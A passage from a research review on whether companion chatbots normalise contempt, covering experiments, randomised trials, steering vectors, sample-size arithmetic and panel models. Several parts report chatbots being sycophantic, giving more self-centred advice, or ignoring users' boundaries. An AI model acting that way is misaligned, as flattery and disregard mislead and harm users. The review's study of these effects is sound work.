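Their five preregistered studies found effects on both attitudes and choices. In one, 195 people watched a video of the same robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance were more willing to support harsh treatment of workers, such as replacing their meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsules (d = 0.38). In another, 280 people read that AI was either good or poor at understanding emotion, then read about poor working conditions at Amazon and chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card that they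 might win. Of those who had read that AI was good at understanding emotion, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. In a third study, 37% of people who read about an emotionally skilled virtual assistant donated a $0.25 bonus to support customer service workers' mental health, compared with 50% of those who read about a more functional one.

The effect reversed when the robot was clearly not human. Among people who had read that it had X-ray and thermal vision, those who saw it dance attributed more humanity to others than those who saw it do parkour. An AI medical service with high cognitive ability but no emotional skill had no significant effect on how much humanity people attributed to others.

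Participants in these studies only watched or read about AI and answered questions right afterwards. They had no relationship with it. A year with a companion chatbot could strengthen the effect or teach users how a machine differs from a person. In Dolan's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (2025), Kim says the research doesn't suggest that AI is inherently harmful to social life, and attributes the problem to judging humans and AI by the same standard of humanness.

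Kim and McGill's results also complicate advice to companion designers. Harrell and Traeger's explanation, that people feel too little empathy for a bot, might suggest making companions seem more human, but Kim and McGill's theory implies that this could make real people seem less human. Gu and colleagues likewise recommend making the boundary between person and machine explicit.

### Children and voice assistants

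Long before companion chatbots, parents worried that habits with machines would carry over to people, because children can shout orders at Siri or Alexa without saying please. *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a phrase learned from a machine would spread. A talking character on a tablet, secretly controlled by a researcher, taught 22 children aged five to ten to say "bungo" whenever it spoke too slowly. Other conversation partners then slowed down too, without mentioning the word.

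Of the 22 children, 77% used "bungo" with a second character and 68% with a parent. At home, 55% still used it, but only four children (18%) said it to a researcher they had not met before. The children were mostly warm and playful with their parents, and some families turned the word into an inside joke.

The study supports both sides to some extent. Children picked up a verbal habit from a machine in minutes and used it with people, as the carry-over hypothesis predicts. But they judged where it would be welcome and mostly didn't use it with a stranger. "Bungo" is a harmless nonsense word, so we can't tell from the study whether children would copy rudeness as quickly or be as careful about where they used it. In a 2021 University of Washington article, Hiniker cautions that talking to a device could still subtly influence children's tone or language with other people.

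Other evidence suggests that people of all ages distinguish between talking to a machine and talking to a person. Cohn, Barreda and colleagues (2024), in *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, found that both children and adults spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to an Alexa speaker than to a person. This shows that they adapt their speech to the listener, but it doesn't rule out carry-over, because someone can speak differently to Alexa and still become less patient with other people.

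### The missing experiment

None of these experiments follows people who abuse a companion, so none directly tests the popular claim. Most are also too short. Tey and colleagues measured harshness within minutes and suggested that a "cool down" period might remove it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) lasted three weeks, but it compared using Replika with playing word games rather than comparing different ways of treating the companion.

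A direct test would vary how the companion responds to contempt. Participants could work on a task over several evenings with a companion that has a woman's name and makes irritating mistakes. Some would insult it without prompting, which avoids the play-acting in Bernays and colleagues' study. The companion would let insults pass with half of these participants, and with the rest it would object calmly and carry on with the task, as Gu and colleagues recommend. A further group would do the task alone.

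The experiment also needs human partners who either tolerate or object to the same treatment. Tey and colleagues could pass GPT-4 off as a person for a few minutes, but over several evenings researchers would probably need real people who follow a script and have agreed to take some abuse. If participants became ruder after a tolerant human but not after a tolerant AI companion, that would be good evidence that they keep their habits with machines separate from their habits with people. If neither partner had an effect, the experiment might be too weak to detect carry-over from either.

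Several days later, in what appears to be an unrelated study, participants would do the feedback task proposed earlier, which measures disrespect towards male and female colleagues. The three views predict different results:

| View | After a tolerant companion, compared with one that objects | After a tolerant companion, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | More disrespect | More disrespect |
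| Separate contexts | No difference | No difference |
| Harmless outlet | Less disrespect | Less disrespect |

Researchers would have to analyse all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who quit because the companion objected. Otherwise the most hostile participants might drop out of only one group. Researchers should also count the insults in each conversation. If an objecting companion reduces disrespect towards other people mainly among participants who stopped insulting it after it objected, that would fit the rehearsal route but wouldn't prove it, because the objection might also have persuaded them or changed their idea of what others accept.

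Such a study would need about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.24, the size that Tey and colleagues found. If half of the effect faded before the follow-up, it would need about 1,090 per group, or more than 5,400 across the five groups. Showing that a companion and a human partner have different effects would take about twice as many people per group, even if the difference were as large as the faded effect.

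## Randomised trials that last weeks or months

Several research teams have assigned people a chatbot for weeks at a time. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people talk to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano compared three weeks of Replika with three weeks of word games. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how warm and personal a chatbot was over four weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose single-session findings appear above, also ran a three-week trial of sycophancy.

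None of the four papers reports a main result on what participants consider right or wrong. The trials do show which related attitudes change within a month, and how hard it is to keep people in a study for that long.

| Trial | What chance decided | People at the start | Finished | Closest outcome to a moral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or one of two voices, and the type of topic | 2,539 | 981 | None among the four main outcomes |
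| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 183 | 155 | None |
| Kirk and colleagues | Five levels of warmth, the topic, and whether the chatbot had a memory | 2,028 | 1,820 | Moral dilemmas and charity donations, with results held for another paper |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI | 1,364 | 84% with AI, 90% without | Intellectual humility |

### Daily use of ChatGPT and Replika

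Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, paid participants $100 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some spoke to a neutral voice and some to an expressive one. They discussed personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly, but every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT was the reason. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could also explain the changes.

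People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. The apparent dose effect could therefore reflect existing differences between people who chose to talk more and those who chose to talk less. A trial of moral norms would have the same problem if researchers compared its heaviest users with its lightest.

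People with the expressive voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for daily use. Adjusting for use is a flaw here because the voice itself affected use, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Among people who used the chatbot for six minutes a day, some voice users did so only because they liked the voice, so they may differ in other ways from people who typed for that long. Comparing everyone in one group with everyone in the other, without adjusting for use, avoids this problem.

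Only 39% of those who enrolled reached the final analysis. Some dropped out, and the researchers excluded others for missing three days in a row, sending too few messages or using the wrong mode. If people who disliked their assigned voice were more likely to drop out, those who remained were no longer a random sample of the people assigned to that voice.

The most interesting finding for moral norms is that automatic classifiers flagged about 14% of the expressive voice's messages as ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3% of the text chatbot's messages. Fang and colleagues suggest that the voice modes may sometimes have cut users off mid-sentence, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, random assignment exposed some participants to more of this disregard than others for a month. If the trial had ended with a few scenarios about pushy behaviour, it could have tested whether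 those participants had come to mind it less.

Guingrich and Graziano had half of their participants talk to Replika for at least ten minutes a day, while the other half used no chatbot and played New York Times word games. Everyone sent time-stamped screenshots as proof. After 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships, but with only 78 and 77 people finishing, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.45 or more. Two items on the scales concern morality, but they cover whether Replika can act morally or immorally, not the user's own standards.

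The trial also gives a reason to distrust users' own accounts of a chatbot's effects on them. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52), but those who saw the word games as more humanlike also reported larger effects from the games (0.33). Some people may give higher answers to both kinds of question.

### Setting a chatbot's warmth with a steering vector

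Researchers usually control a chatbot's manner with written instructions, which a user can undermine by asking for something else. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. At each of its layers, a language model represents the conversation as long lists of numbers, called activations, from which it works out the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

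h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the steering vector and λ for its strength. Kirk and colleagues found v using about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a warm, personal reply with a distant one. They adjusted v until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. At λ = +1, the chatbot claimed to have feelings and experiences and expressed personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was the unmodified model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

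In simulated tests, users asked the chatbot to change its style partway through a conversation. Steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale of warmth, while models given written instructions shifted by about 4 points. The steered models' stability would be valuable in a trial of moral norms, because participants who want sympathy might otherwise persuade a challenging chatbot to become sympathetic within a week, leaving the two groups with much the same chatbot.

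A steering vector can change more than researchers intend. As the warmth setting rose from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%. Kirk and colleagues used a narrower range in the trial, but part of any apparent effect of warmth could still come from the chatbot agreeing more with users. To study contempt, researchers would need a vector that makes a chatbot object to contempt, and would have to check that it doesn't also change how friendly or useful the chatbot is.

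The participants were a representative sample of UK adults, who talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed personal matters and half discussed government policy. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Attachment, however, grew. People with a warm version were about 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The arithmetic in the section on single sessions treated every conversation as having the same effect, but these results suggest that some responses fade with repetition and others grow.

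Four weeks with a warm chatbot also raised people's belief that AI systems are actually conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one session, the difference a month later was less than 1 point and not statistically significant. This is evidence that repeated conversations can change a general belief about AI as well as an opinion of one chatbot. But participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, and the effect of one session may have faded before the follow-up. The finding also may not extend to moral norms such as respect for women, because a chatbot that claims to have feelings gives users an apparent reason to believe that AI has them but no comparable reason to despise women.

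Kirk and colleagues also classified each person's responses over time. About 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person showed this pattern. Researchers could classify moral change in the same way, which would help if a few users shift a lot and most don't shift. But they would need to set a minimum size for a shift. Kirk and colleagues' main classification used only the direction of change, so a tiny rise counted as much as a steep one.

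Every week, participants also discussed a moral dilemma and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues left the results for a separate paper. Those results should show whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive on moral questions, including a decision about real money, after four weeks of being warm to users. They would not show whether users become more contemptuous when a companion chatbot doesn't challenge their contempt.

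### Three weeks of affirmation

Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to testing the affirmation route. People in the three AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics, each about a questionable step they had taken or were considering, such as refusing to help someone or ending a friendship. The sycophantic chatbot supported their view, the neutral one presented several perspectives, and the challenging one looked for flaws in their reasoning. A no-AI group only answered surveys at the beginning and end.

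Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to take personal problems to it rather than to friends and family (d = 0.19). They were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale, d = 0.20), although this was an exploratory measure. They were no less intellectually humble (d = 0.01) and spent no less time with other people (d = −0.03).

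Intellectual humility is the willingness to accept that one might be wrong. If affirmation made people generally surer of themselves, humility should have fallen and self-regard risen. Participants did not come to rate themselves more favourably against the average person either (d = 0.06). With about 340 people in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.15, so a moderate loss of humility over three weeks is unlikely, but a loss of 0.1 remains possible. The humility measure is also general, so it could miss a change in one area of life. The man in the invented case could lose his doubts about how he talks to women while staying as open as ever to being wrong about politics or football.

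Both groups in the comparison of social time used a chatbot, so the result shows only that the sycophantic chatbot did not reduce people's social time more than the neutral one. It does not show whether chatbots replace human company. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared use with non-use in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, and found that people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw others in person more often than people who gave them up for a day. It therefore remains plausible that chatbot use shifts moral norms by leaving users with less correction from other people, even though most people in this study used AI for practical tasks.

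Ibrahim and colleagues also analysed the advice and found that the sycophantic chatbot's was less considerate of others and more focused on the user. Participants said they were more likely to act on it. The trial thus randomly assigned some people to three weeks of more selfish advice, but did not directly measure whether they came to judge selfish conduct less harshly. Adding a dozen scenarios to the first and last surveys would have filled this gap with little extra work.

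### Oxford's trial on perceptions of other people

The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a project under way from January to December 2026 that includes a randomised trial lasting several months. The trial will measure how different kinds of chatbot use change how people evaluate others and what they expect of them. The researchers also want to know whether a chatbot that seems female affects beliefs about women, and whether any change carries over into helping or harming people.

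These outcomes cover more of the steps between attitude and conduct than those of the four completed trials. But a lower opinion of women's competence is different from a belief that belittling them is acceptable, so the trial would be more useful here if it measured both. It also focuses on the kind of use and the chatbot's apparent gender, so if users' views of women worsened, researchers would still need to find out whether affirmation was the cause.

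### Two older trials outside AI

Media researchers have run longer trials than these, and two of them are useful models. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) assigned 77 adults to play Grand Theft Auto V, The Sims 3 or neither for two months. Grand Theft Auto V is an intensely violent game about three criminals, and The Sims 3 is about managing characters' daily lives (*Is playing violent video games a risk factor for aggressive behaviour?*). Kühn and colleagues measured aggression, empathy and, unusually, sexist attitudes, and found no significant changes either straight afterwards or two months later.

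The result counts against large effects but cannot rule out small ones, because with about 25 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.8 or more. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* similarly argues that the typical effect of violent games is not large, so some studies will inevitably miss it. That is fair, but the same argument could excuse any null result, so each one should be judged by which effects the trial could rule out.

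The second model is Elizabeth Levy Paluck's *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), the Rwandan radio trial mentioned earlier. For a year, some communities listened to a drama about reconciliation and others to one about health. The reconciliation drama changed what listeners thought other people accepted on subjects such as intermarriage and open disagreement. It also changed some of their behaviour, but had little effect on their personal beliefs.

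Chatbots may not work the same way, because Paluck's participants listened in groups and could see how their neighbours reacted, whereas the man in the invented case talks to his companion alone. Her result may apply better to teenagers who show each other their chats, or to a workplace where everyone uses the same assistant. To test this, researchers would have to randomise whole friendship groups or workplaces.

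### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers compare two equal groups of n people. Measured in standard deviations, the difference between the groups has a standard error of √(2/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the 80% chance). Solving for n gives:

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

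A trial needs 392 people per group to detect d = 0.2, and 1,570 to detect d = 0.1. Halving the effect size to be detected quadruples the number of people needed.

Three features of a real trial change these figures. Measuring attitudes at the start helps, because researchers can subtract much of the variation that was there already. If first and last scores correlate at r, the trial needs only 1 − r² as many people. Partial compliance works against it. If only a share c of the group follows its instructions, the average effect shrinks to c times its full size, and the number needed grows by 1/c². Finally, if a share q drops out, researchers must recruit 1/(1 − q) times as many. Together:

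n = 15.7 × (1 − r²) / [d² × c² × (1 − q)]

The table adds the adjustments one at a time. The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption. The compliance rate of 81% and the dropout rate of 20% come from Zhao and colleagues.

| People needed per group | d = 0.2 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic calculation | 392 | 1,570 |
| With a baseline measure (r = 0.7) | 200 | 801 |
| With 81% compliance as well | 305 | 1,220 |
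| With 20% dropout as well | 381 | 1,525 |

The baseline measure roughly offsets the other two problems. If only 39% of participants stayed to the end, as in Fang and colleagues' trial, the last figure would be about 3,160. The calculation also assumes that nobody in the comparison group starts using the companion. If 10% did, c would fall from 0.81 to 0.71.

A larger sample makes up for the number of people who drop out, but it does not remove the bias if different kinds of people drop out of each group. Suppose one group gets a companion that objects to contempt, and the 10% of that group who are most tolerant of contempt quit. If tolerance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average among those who remain falls by 3.9 points even though nobody has changed their mind. That fall is equivalent to d = 0.2, which is as large as many effects in this field. Researchers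 should therefore keep surveying people who stop using the companion, and pay them to answer.

Zhao and colleagues' trial shows the risk of uneven dropout. Of the people who gave up AI for two weeks, 14% dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of those who gave it up for a day. The two-week group was offered a bonus of $80 and the one-day group $5.71, which may explain the gap. A statistical correction for the missing people gave similar results, but such corrections can only use what researchers know about them.

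Randomising whole groups, as Paluck did, also requires more participants, because members of a group tend to think alike, so each adds less information. The required number rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the size of each group and ICC is the share of the variation in attitudes that lies between groups. For school classes of 25 and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 2.2, so a trial that would need 1,570 pupils per condition if it randomised them individually would need about 3,450 if it randomised classes.

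Researchers could instead recruit only the people most likely to change. If men who already lean hostile shift by d = 0.4 and other users hardly shift, a trial of those men would need only 98 per group. But it would also concentrate the risk of harm on the people with the greatest potential to hurt others.

### What researchers may assign

Researchers should not run the clearest test of the critics' claim, which would give some people a companion built to promote contempt for women. Participants can consent only to risks to themselves, and their sisters and colleagues would bear much of the harm. Debriefing might not undo the harm. Teng and colleagues reported altered moral ratings two weeks after a single-session experiment with much milder content.

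Most critics worry about ordinary companions that go along with whatever the user says. A trial of deliberate propaganda would not settle whether those companions do any harm, although without one it is harder to prove how dangerous the worst products are.

Less extreme trials are harder to judge. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which uncritical support could do real harm, then assigned some people a chatbot that gave such support. A university ethics board approved the trial, and 12 conversations about everyday dilemmas seem defensible. A year of such conversations would be much harder to justify, particularly if the researchers chose people for their hostile views.

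Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers, along with weekly educational material and a full explanation at the end. Participants pressed it only for technical problems. But someone whose standards are slipping may not see anything to report, so a trial of moral norms would also need regular measurements, an independent person who sees the results as they come in, and a stopping rule set in advance.

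### What the safer designs estimate

Researchers have at least three ways to randomise exposure without making anyone's companion worse. Each answers a different question.

| Design | Comparison | Whose effect it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning a more challenging version | The usual companion against one that objects to contempt | People willing to use either version |
| Paid abstention | Carrying on against taking a break | Existing users who accept the payment |
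| Encouragement | People offered a companion against people not offered one | People who use it only because of the offer |

Assigning some users a version of the companion that challenges them more fits the invented case best, because it changes how the companion responds without changing the rest of their evening. The other group keeps the version they would have used anyway, so the trial exposes nobody to extra risk from affirmation. Companies could also learn directly from the result whether redesigning a companion is worthwhile.

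However, as with the single-session comparison of affirming and critical chatbots, a gap might arise only because the challenging companion had argued its users out of some contempt. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in a three-week study of sycophantic, balanced and challenging chatbots, Cheng and colleagues found that people with the challenging one increasingly asked it to evaluate right and wrong. Trends in overall use of the chatbots for personal judgments did not differ significantly between the three groups. Adding a group without a companion to the trial would help to show which of the two companions had changed people.

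A trial can also pay people to stop using chatbots. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from any device. People who went two weeks without AI were slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day (by 0.10 standard deviations), and the difference remained two weeks after participants were allowed to use AI again. The effect was larger among people who had held an account for longer, which a trial on new users could not have shown.

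Trials that ask people to stop using a chatbot will miss those who can't imagine giving up their companion, because they will not sign up. Only 3.2% of the conversations collected in this trial concerned relationships or personal reflection. A sudden break could harm people who depend on a companion, so researchers would need to offer them support and let them resume use at any time.

A deeper problem for studying normalization is that a break reveals only the part of an effect that disappears during the break. Suppose a companion has shifted a user's attitude as far as it is going to, and 98% of the shift survives each day without a conversation. About 75% is then left after two weeks, as worked out earlier. If the full effect were d = 0.2, the groups would differ by about 0.05, and the trial would need about 6,500 people per group to detect the difference. If half the shift disappeared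 each day, the groups would differ by nearly the full effect. Abstention trials are therefore worst at detecting the lasting changes that critics fear most, and a null result would be weak evidence against such changes.

In an encouragement design, researchers offer a random half of a sample something that makes use more likely, such as a free subscription, and then let everyone choose whether to use the chatbot. Suppose 60% of those with the offer use a companion chatbot over the next year, compared with 35% of the rest, and the group with the offer ends up 0.5 points more tolerant of contempt on average. The offer changed the behaviour of only a quarter of that group, so the estimated effect on those people is 0.5/0.25 = 2 points.

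The division is valid only if the offer affects attitudes solely through use of the companion, and if it puts nobody off using one. An advertisement that showed a compliant girlfriend, for example, might affect attitudes to women by itself. The estimate also leaves out people like the man in the invented case, who would have used a companion with or without an offer. If use differs between the groups by only 25 percentage points, c is 0.25 and the required sample is sixteen times larger, about 25,000 people per group for an effect of d = 0.1. A company with millions of users could make that many random offers cheaply, but it would have to persuade the recipients, including those who ignored the offer, to answer questions about right and wrong a year later.

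## Following users over time without assigning them

Cost and ethics limit what researchers can assign, so much of the evidence on long-term use will have to come from people who chose their own companion chatbots. A panel study surveys the same people several times without trying to influence how much they use a chatbot.

A single survey can't show whether the use or the attitude came first. In *Digital Companions*, Arvidsson surveyed 401 British men aged 18 to 25 to find out whether using AI for emotional connection is associated with hostile sexism and entitlement. Arvidsson suggests that relationships with AI may particularly appeal to more entitled and sexist men, which would be a selection effect. But an AI companion that made its users more sexist would produce the same pattern.

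A null result from one survey is just as ambiguous. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that usage did not directly predict loneliness. The chatbots may have had no effect, or the loneliest people may have used them most and become less lonely as a result, and the two tendencies cancelled out.

Repeated surveys let researchers measure chatbot use before they measure attitudes. If men who use a companion chatbot heavily in January are more contemptuous of women in May, their contempt in May can't have caused their use in January. But resentment of women from before January could have caused both.

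### The cross-lagged model

The usual way to analyse a panel is the cross-lagged model, which predicts each variable from the earlier values of both:

tolerance₂ = a + β × tolerance₁ + γ × use₁ + error

use₂ = b + α × use₁ + δ × tolerance₁ + error

The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the earlier and later survey. β and α measure how well people's earlier answers predict their later ones. γ is the supposed effect of the companion, meaning how much more tolerant of contempt heavier users become than lighter users who started with the same score. δ measures selection, the tendency of more tolerant people to later use the companion more.

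γ can be positive even when the companion has no effect. Suppose one man's tolerance of contempt usually sits at 50 on the 100-point scale, and he talks to his companion for an hour a day. Another man's usually sits at 40, and he talks to his for 20 minutes a day. In January the first man is in a good mood and the second in a bad one, so both score 45. By May they are back to 50 and 40. The cross-lagged model compares people who had the same score in January, so the 10-point gap in May looks like an effect of heavier use, but it is regression to the mean, which also complicated the Hong Kong experiment.

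The same thing happens in a whole sample. If all the variables are standardised, then:

γ = (r_UT₂ − r_T₁T₂ × r_UT₁) / (1 − r_UT₁²)

Here r_UT₁ and r_UT₂ are the correlations of earlier use with earlier and later tolerance, and r_T₁T₂ is the correlation between the two tolerance scores. Suppose use and tolerance are correlated, both with each other and over time, only because of stable differences between people. If tolerance correlates at 0.6 from one survey to the next, and earlier use correlates at 0.3 with tolerance at either survey, then γ = (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.13, although the true effect is zero.

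### Separating stable differences from change

The random-intercept cross-lagged model deals with this by splitting every score into parts:

tolerance of person i at survey t = sample average at t + Tᵢ + wᵢₜ

use by person i at survey t = sample average at t + Uᵢ + vᵢₜ

Tᵢ and Uᵢ are the random intercepts, which capture how far a person's usual level is from the average. The remainders, wᵢₜ and vᵢₜ, are how far that person is from their own usual level at the time of the survey. The model then looks for effects only among the remainders:

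wᵢₜ = β × wᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γ × vᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + error

vᵢₜ = α × vᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + δ × wᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + error

Now γ shows whether people become more tolerant than usual after using the companion more than usual. Neither man in the example used his companion more than usual, so the changes in their scores no longer look like an effect of using it. The table gives the results for the whole sample, assuming that use is as stable as tolerance.

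| | True value | Cross-lagged model | Random-intercept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of use on later tolerance | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Effect of tolerance on later use | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Correlation between usual use and usual tolerance | 0.5 | not estimated | 0.5 |

The random-intercept model needs at least three surveys. Measuring two variables in two surveys gives 10 variances and covariances, too few to estimate the model's 13 unknowns. A third survey raises the total to 21, just enough to estimate the 20 unknowns in the three-survey model.

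The model also has two weaknesses that matter for normalization. A man who talks to his companion for an hour every evening throughout the study adds almost nothing to the estimate of γ, because he never departs from his usual use. And if the companion changed him before the first survey, the model counts that change as part of his usual level, a stable difference between him and other people.

The other weakness is measurement error. Suppose tolerance scores have a reliability of 0.8, so 20% of their variation is random error, and another 60% is stable. Only the remaining 20% is real change, so once the model removes the stable part, half of what is left is error. If the same is true of use, a correlation between real changes in use and tolerance will appear at half its true size. Self-reported use would make this worse.

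### What the chatbot panels have found

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys, spaced four months apart, and 979 answered all of them. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had recently used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

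The answer depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, isolation predicted more chatbot use four months later, and more use predicted more isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

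In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is a more stable trait than a feeling of isolation, so a technology is less likely to shift it. That is plausible, but one significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that the two effects differ, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory. A study of moral norms could run into the same problem. Chatbot use might change people's answers to a question about how much they have been bothered by contempt lately without changing their scores on a scale of settled moral views. The settled views would matter more for normalization.

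*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later well-being after the researchers adjusted for earlier well-being and later use. But intensive users tended to remain so, and people who used chatbots intensively at the second survey had lower well-being at that time. The researchers therefore infer an indirect effect of about −0.03 standard deviations through sustained use.

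This inference is weaker than the year-long gap suggests, because it relies on a link between use and well-being measured in the same survey. People whose well-being had fallen during the year might have turned to chatbots because of it. The finding that heavier users spent less time with other people has the same weakness, since only the second survey asked about time with others. With only two surveys, the researchers also couldn't use the random-intercept model, and they don't know whether Character.AI changed its models or moderation in the meantime.

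The study is still relevant to the idea that a companion harms users by replacing people who would correct them, because it found the pattern this idea predicts. But loneliness and well-being are not moral norms, and a user's well-being can improve a lot over a year in which the companion keeps telling him that his contempt is justified.

No panel published by December 2026 appears to have tracked sexism, aggression or moral attitudes among companion users. The closest is *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, which surveyed Chinese university students in four waves about their generative AI use. It also measured moral disengagement, the habit of excusing conduct one would otherwise consider wrong. More morally disengaged students later depended more on AI for academic work (β = 0.36, or 0.21 after adjusting for habitual and creative use). This links moral attitude to later use, so it can't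 show that AI loosened anyone's standards. It adds to the reasons to expect selection, as does *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators*, which found that morally disengaged people were more likely to use AI unethically.

### Violent games and Czech adolescents

Research on violent games has gone further, though researchers have mostly measured aggression. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2024), in *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?*, surveyed 3,010 Czech adolescents up to four times at six-month intervals. The youngest were 11 at the start. Participants named up to three games they played most, and the researchers scored each person's exposure from 0 to 5 based on the most violent game they named.

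Adolescents who usually played more violent games were also usually more aggressive, with correlations of 0.24 for physical and 0.12 for verbal aggression. But when someone's games became more violent than usual for them, neither their aggression nor their empathy was significantly different six months later. There were some inconsistent signs of selection, in which aggression leads adolescents to choose more violent games. A rise in physical aggression preceded more violent games in one six-month period and less violent games in another. Breuer, Vogelgesang and colleagues (2015), in *Violent Video Games and Physical Aggression*, had earlier found evidence of selection among German adolescents.

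The Czech results don't rule out a large effect on physical aggression in the final six months, when only 1,052 participants remained. The three estimates were −0.02, −0.08 and 0.06, and the confidence interval for the last ran from −0.04 to 0.16, which includes the 0.12 that Lacko and colleagues count as a large effect in this kind of model. By that standard, the entirely false effect of 0.13 in the worked example would also count as large.

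Teng and Bushman challenged the study in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026). They made six criticisms:

- Lacko and colleagues inferred cause from correlational data.
- They misdescribed the General Aggression Model, the theory that repeated exposure to violent media makes people more aggressive and less empathetic.
- They found an unexpected positive link between empathy and aggression.
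- Their measures were of questionable validity.
- Too much of their data was missing.
- Their statistical model had too many parameters.

Teng and Bushman then reanalysed the same data. They too found that people who usually played more violent games were more aggressive. Within individuals, however, more violent play went with less aggression. The one change that fitted the theory was a fall in cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what other people feel.

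Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026), in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, conceded some smaller points, including hypotheses printed the wrong way round. Their conclusions hardly changed when they handled the missing data differently and fitted smaller models. Some results depended on how they scored violence. For example, a player of one game rated 4 has a higher maximum than a player of three games rated 1, 2 and 2, but a lower sum. No scoring method consistently supported the General Aggression Model.

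They also reported errors in the critics' data. One participant's games were rated 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but the average in the critics' file was 4. The fall in empathy was no longer significant in a model that kept each effect the same size in every six-month period.

The most important disagreement is about what a within-person estimate can detect. Teng and Bushman argue that adolescents have already been playing violent games for years when a study begins, so accumulated effects appear mainly as differences between people. Lacko and colleagues reply that the link between violent games and aggression should then differ between older and younger participants, and that neither analysis found this. They add that a theory compatible with positive, negative and null results can't be tested.

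The reply about age is convincing only if the effect was still growing after the age of 11. But the critics can't rely on differences between people either, since selection would produce the same differences. A study of companion chatbots could address this by recruiting people who have never used one, measuring their attitudes, and following them through their first year of use. Selection would still affect who started using one, but the chatbot could not have influenced their starting attitudes.

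Aggression and moral attitudes may also change separately. Lacko and colleagues describe a three-wave study of Chinese adolescents from 2019 in which aggression rose when violent gaming increased, but moral disengagement did not.

### Pornography and attitudes to women

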